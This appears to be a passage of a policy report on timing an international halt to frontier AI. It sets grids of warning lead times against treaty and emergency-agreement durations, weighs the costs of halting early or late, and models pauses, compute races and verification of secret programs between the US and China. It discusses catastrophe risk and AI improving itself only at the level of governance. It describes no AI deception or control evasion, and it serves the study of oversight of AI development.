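A halt comes in time only if the usable warning is at least as long as the halt time. The grid below uses three lead times from the measured cases. The shortest is the 2 months between a model completing half the steps of The Last Ones and the first finished attack. The next is the 12 months between the first expert-level exercise and that same attack. The last is the 28 months between school word problems and Olympiad gold, the longest lead time that has ended. Delays shorten the usable warning by half a month if assessors work inside the companies with early access, and by five and a half months if they don't.

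The halt times come mostly from the precedents. Of the treaties that states negotiated from scratch, the Montreal Protocol was the fastest, taking 31 months from the first talks on limits to the first freeze. Emergency agreements among a few states took four months in 1958 and almost twelve months after the Cuban missile crisis. There is no precedent for a halt that states have negotiated and can verify in advance, so the one-month figure for that case is an assumption. It allows a few days to stop training and the rest of the month for states to accept that the agreed condition has been met.

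| Lead time | Usable warning | Treaty from nothing (31 months) | Emergency agreement (4 to 12 months) | Prepared halt (1 month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, early access | 1.5 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 2 months, no early access | −3.5 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 12 months, early access | 11.5 months | Too late | In time, unless it takes the full 12 | In time |
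| 12 months, no early access | 6.5 months | Too late | In time only if it takes 6.5 months or less | In time |
| 28 months, early access | 27.5 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| 28 months, no early access | 22.5 months | Too late | In time | In time |

A treaty negotiated from nothing comes too late even with the longest lead time and the best access. A prepared halt fails only when the lead time is short and outsiders get access to models late. With a two-month lead and early access, it succeeds by two weeks, so it would also fail if arguments over the test results took more than two extra weeks.

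Emergency agreements are the uncertain case. If one side refuses to stop until monitoring equipment is in place, which could take one to two years, such an agreement can work only with the long lead time. States could avoid the wait with a cruder halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

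The 12-month row may also overstate the time available for network attacks. Their most recent lead time, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, was five months. With early access, governments would have four and a half months, barely enough for the fastest emergency agreement. Without it, they would hear of the warning two weeks after a company had the dangerous model.

One country can gain time for an international halt by pausing first. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could order its companies to pause today with little setup, and that China would then need about a year to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated six months. Either lead could leave enough time for an emergency agreement even after a short warning, provided the government ordered the pause before the dangerous model existed.

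### Stop now, or wait for a signal

Some researchers conclude that no later signal will leave enough time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting to driving toward a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is shouldn't brake at the last moment, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, and its eventual pause might surprise everyone and leave too little time to coordinate. Westover would restrict AI research in the United States first and then seek an international ban. The rows of the grid with short warning times support this view, because only a halt prepared in advance would be fast enough, and no such halt exists.

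Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. He wants to slow AI development but not stop it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a partial answer. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore give up part of its lead and still keep pace.

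That works only if China can't copy the results. Parrack warns that theft of models could erase the lead overnight. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if America slowed down. They single out distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, as a source of Chinese progress that the United States could do something about. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would also have less to copy.

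Others want to agree on the conditions now and act when they are met, as in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, on the premise that the world doesn't yet have them (Fortune, 2026). The commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the signers did not ask for a slowdown now. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to pause and later resume from a worse position, but expects governments to try to slow AI soon anyway. Leicht expects them to choose bad mechanisms if nobody works out good ones beforehand.

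Conditions are hard to rely on because someone has to declare them met. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their team's median forecasts place that point between 2027 and 2030. But they warn that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that point has come. Westover expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve models they should block.

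Conditions that auditors can measure would help. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use all their computing power and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A later law could then limit the share spent on making models more capable, because the accounting would already be in place. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also has a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, before states are ready to accept a halt. Both proposals would shorten the time it takes to halt once somebody has decided that models are dangerous, but neither settles how to decide that.

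The case for waiting rests on the record of early signals. For example, AI beat most experts on a virology test shortly before a laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Luca Righetti's call for more convincing tests also supports waiting. But the most convincing evidence, success at the whole task, arrives too late to give any warning. Governments can improve the evidence faster, for example by running laboratory trials more often. They would still need a way to act on it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements, and waiting improves only the ability to evaluate risk.

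In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change society gradually, and argued that governments should mainly build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn any assumptions about what AI can't do. If that is right, defenses built for today's models may not be enough. But resilience doesn't depend on guessing the lead time. Repairing old software, for example, helps against open-weight models, which no halt can withdraw, and it helps if a halt comes too late.

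### The cost of halting too early or too late

Halting because of a false alarm delays useful medicines and products, costs investors money and makes the next alarm harder to believe, but a halt that comes too late may not prevent the harm.

Suppose governments see an early sign of danger, such as success at component tasks, and half of such signs are false alarms. If the danger is real, AI systems become able to do the whole task 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 months after the sign, with equal probability. Conclusive evidence appears six months after the sign, but only if the danger is real. An unnecessary halt does 10 units of harm, and a late one does 100.

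| Halt time | Chance of being too late if the danger is real: early sign | Same: conclusive evidence | Expected cost: early sign | Expected cost: conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 months | 0% | 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 12 months | 20% | 60% | 15 | 30 |
| 31 months | 100% | 100% | 55 | 50 |

The longer a halt takes to put in place, the weaker the evidence on which governments should start it. If it takes one month, they should wait for conclusive evidence. If it takes four months, they should act on the early sign when halting late would do more than five times as much harm as halting unnecessarily. If it takes 12 months, that threshold falls to two and a half times.

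If a halt takes 31 months, even the early sign comes too late. To be sure of stopping a danger that arrives eight months after the early sign, governments would have to start 23 months before the sign appears. The example leaves out the benefits lost by halting six months sooner when the danger is real. Counting them would make waiting look slightly better.

People disagree sharply about whether too much AI regulation would do more harm than too little. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little, and thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that because investment drives much of AI's rapid progress, a pause could frighten investors and start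 a long slump from which the industry might not recover. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

If an unnecessary halt also caused a loss of 100 units, acting on the early sign would have an expected loss of 60 with a 12-month halt, compared with 30 for waiting. Two people could therefore agree on every lead time in the grid and still want opposite policies. The precedents partly support KatjaGrace's view on restarting, since the nuclear powers resumed testing less than three years after they stopped. But states controlled and funded those tests, whereas AI depends on private investors who might put their money elsewhere.

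### What a training halt leaves in place

The grid does not account for danger that keeps growing after training stops. Under the kind of halt that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and users could keep finding new ways to use them. Since testing with a small token budget can miss about nine months of progress, a model that seemed six months short of a dangerous ability when training stopped might already have it.

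Testing with large budgets removes part of this problem, but better tools can still appear after the halt. If they added the equivalent of three months of progress, an 11.5-month warning would shrink to 8.5 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if the halt limits only computing power, better data and algorithms would also keep improving the models it allows.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of operating a model from the risk of training a more capable one. A pause removes the training risk while it lasts, but the operating risk continues. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause near the start adds only about a 2% chance of catastrophe, because the existing model isn't very dangerous yet. A pause near the end would leave a much more dangerous model running. This is another reason to halt early, or to restrict access to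 existing models as well.

Governments can quickly restrict access to AI models, but only those that companies keep on their own servers. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to Fortune, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### When negotiations make rivals hurry

Developers might hurry once talks begin, as the nuclear powers did with their tests in 1958. If AI progress became 50% faster on the day talks opened, 11.5 months of warning would shrink to 7.7 months. The fastest emergency agreement would still be in time, but one that took nine months would now be too late.

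A country that is behind has another reason to hurry. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Commentary from the legal think tank LawAI suggests that rough equality could make both countries more cautious, because each would have to take seriously the possibility of losing.

Equality in computing power might help states reach an agreement but make it harder to keep. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

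Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by choosing a cutoff date in the past. One of Westover's suggested rules would ban using models made after January 2026 for AI research. A company that rushed to finish a new model during the talks could not use it to build the next one. Lifland favors pausing American research before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two governments are at a much earlier stage. The Center for American Progress thought nobody should expect their September dialogue to produce a treaty, but urged them to start discussing how to slow AI down.

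### How long a delay might last and what it would buy

Most of the published estimates come from one group, the AI Futures Project, so they share many assumptions.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively | Lifland |
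| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year until AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |
| Slow down only in the United States | At most about a year | Lifland and colleagues |
| Reach an agreement between the United States and China | Years, possibly decades | Lifland and colleagues |

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a politically demanding agreement that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan assumes a president who can quickly make the companies comply, negotiate inspections and commit the country for a decade.

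*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which comes from outside the group, estimates the effect of a slowdown that would happen without a negotiated agreement. If computing power grows more slowly, as OpenAI's spending forecasts suggested, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates now look too late, because the estimate starts from the old seven-month doubling time and assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up its own research.

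*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of relevant safety work done during a delay matters more than the number of months. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race, 27% if both pause for 12 months to do safety research, and 7% if they pause for 24 months. But those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely developed AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the other country's program remains dangerous until it has done the same, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

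The productivity of safety research is just as uncertain. In the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then resumes development while that research continues. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy could meet both the scenario's risk limit and its 12-month limit on delay. Customers would lose all the value they would otherwise have received from AI services in the first two years, or 13% of the value over five years. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%.

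A halt also has to last long enough for that work. In the mutual-pause model, monitoring makes cheating unattractive even if it catches only 32% of secret programs in time, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan's agreement holds for 25.5 months instead of about 19 if both countries also commit to matching safety research that each can verify.

If the halt collapsed after two years, the next warning could be much shorter. Computing power in the model keeps growing during a pause, so countries could by then do research about four times as fast. A dangerous ability that was twelve months away when the halt began would be about three months away. Lifland and colleagues worry about this accumulation of chips, and the AI Futures Project has proposed that each country be able to destroy the other's AI hardware if an agreement fails.
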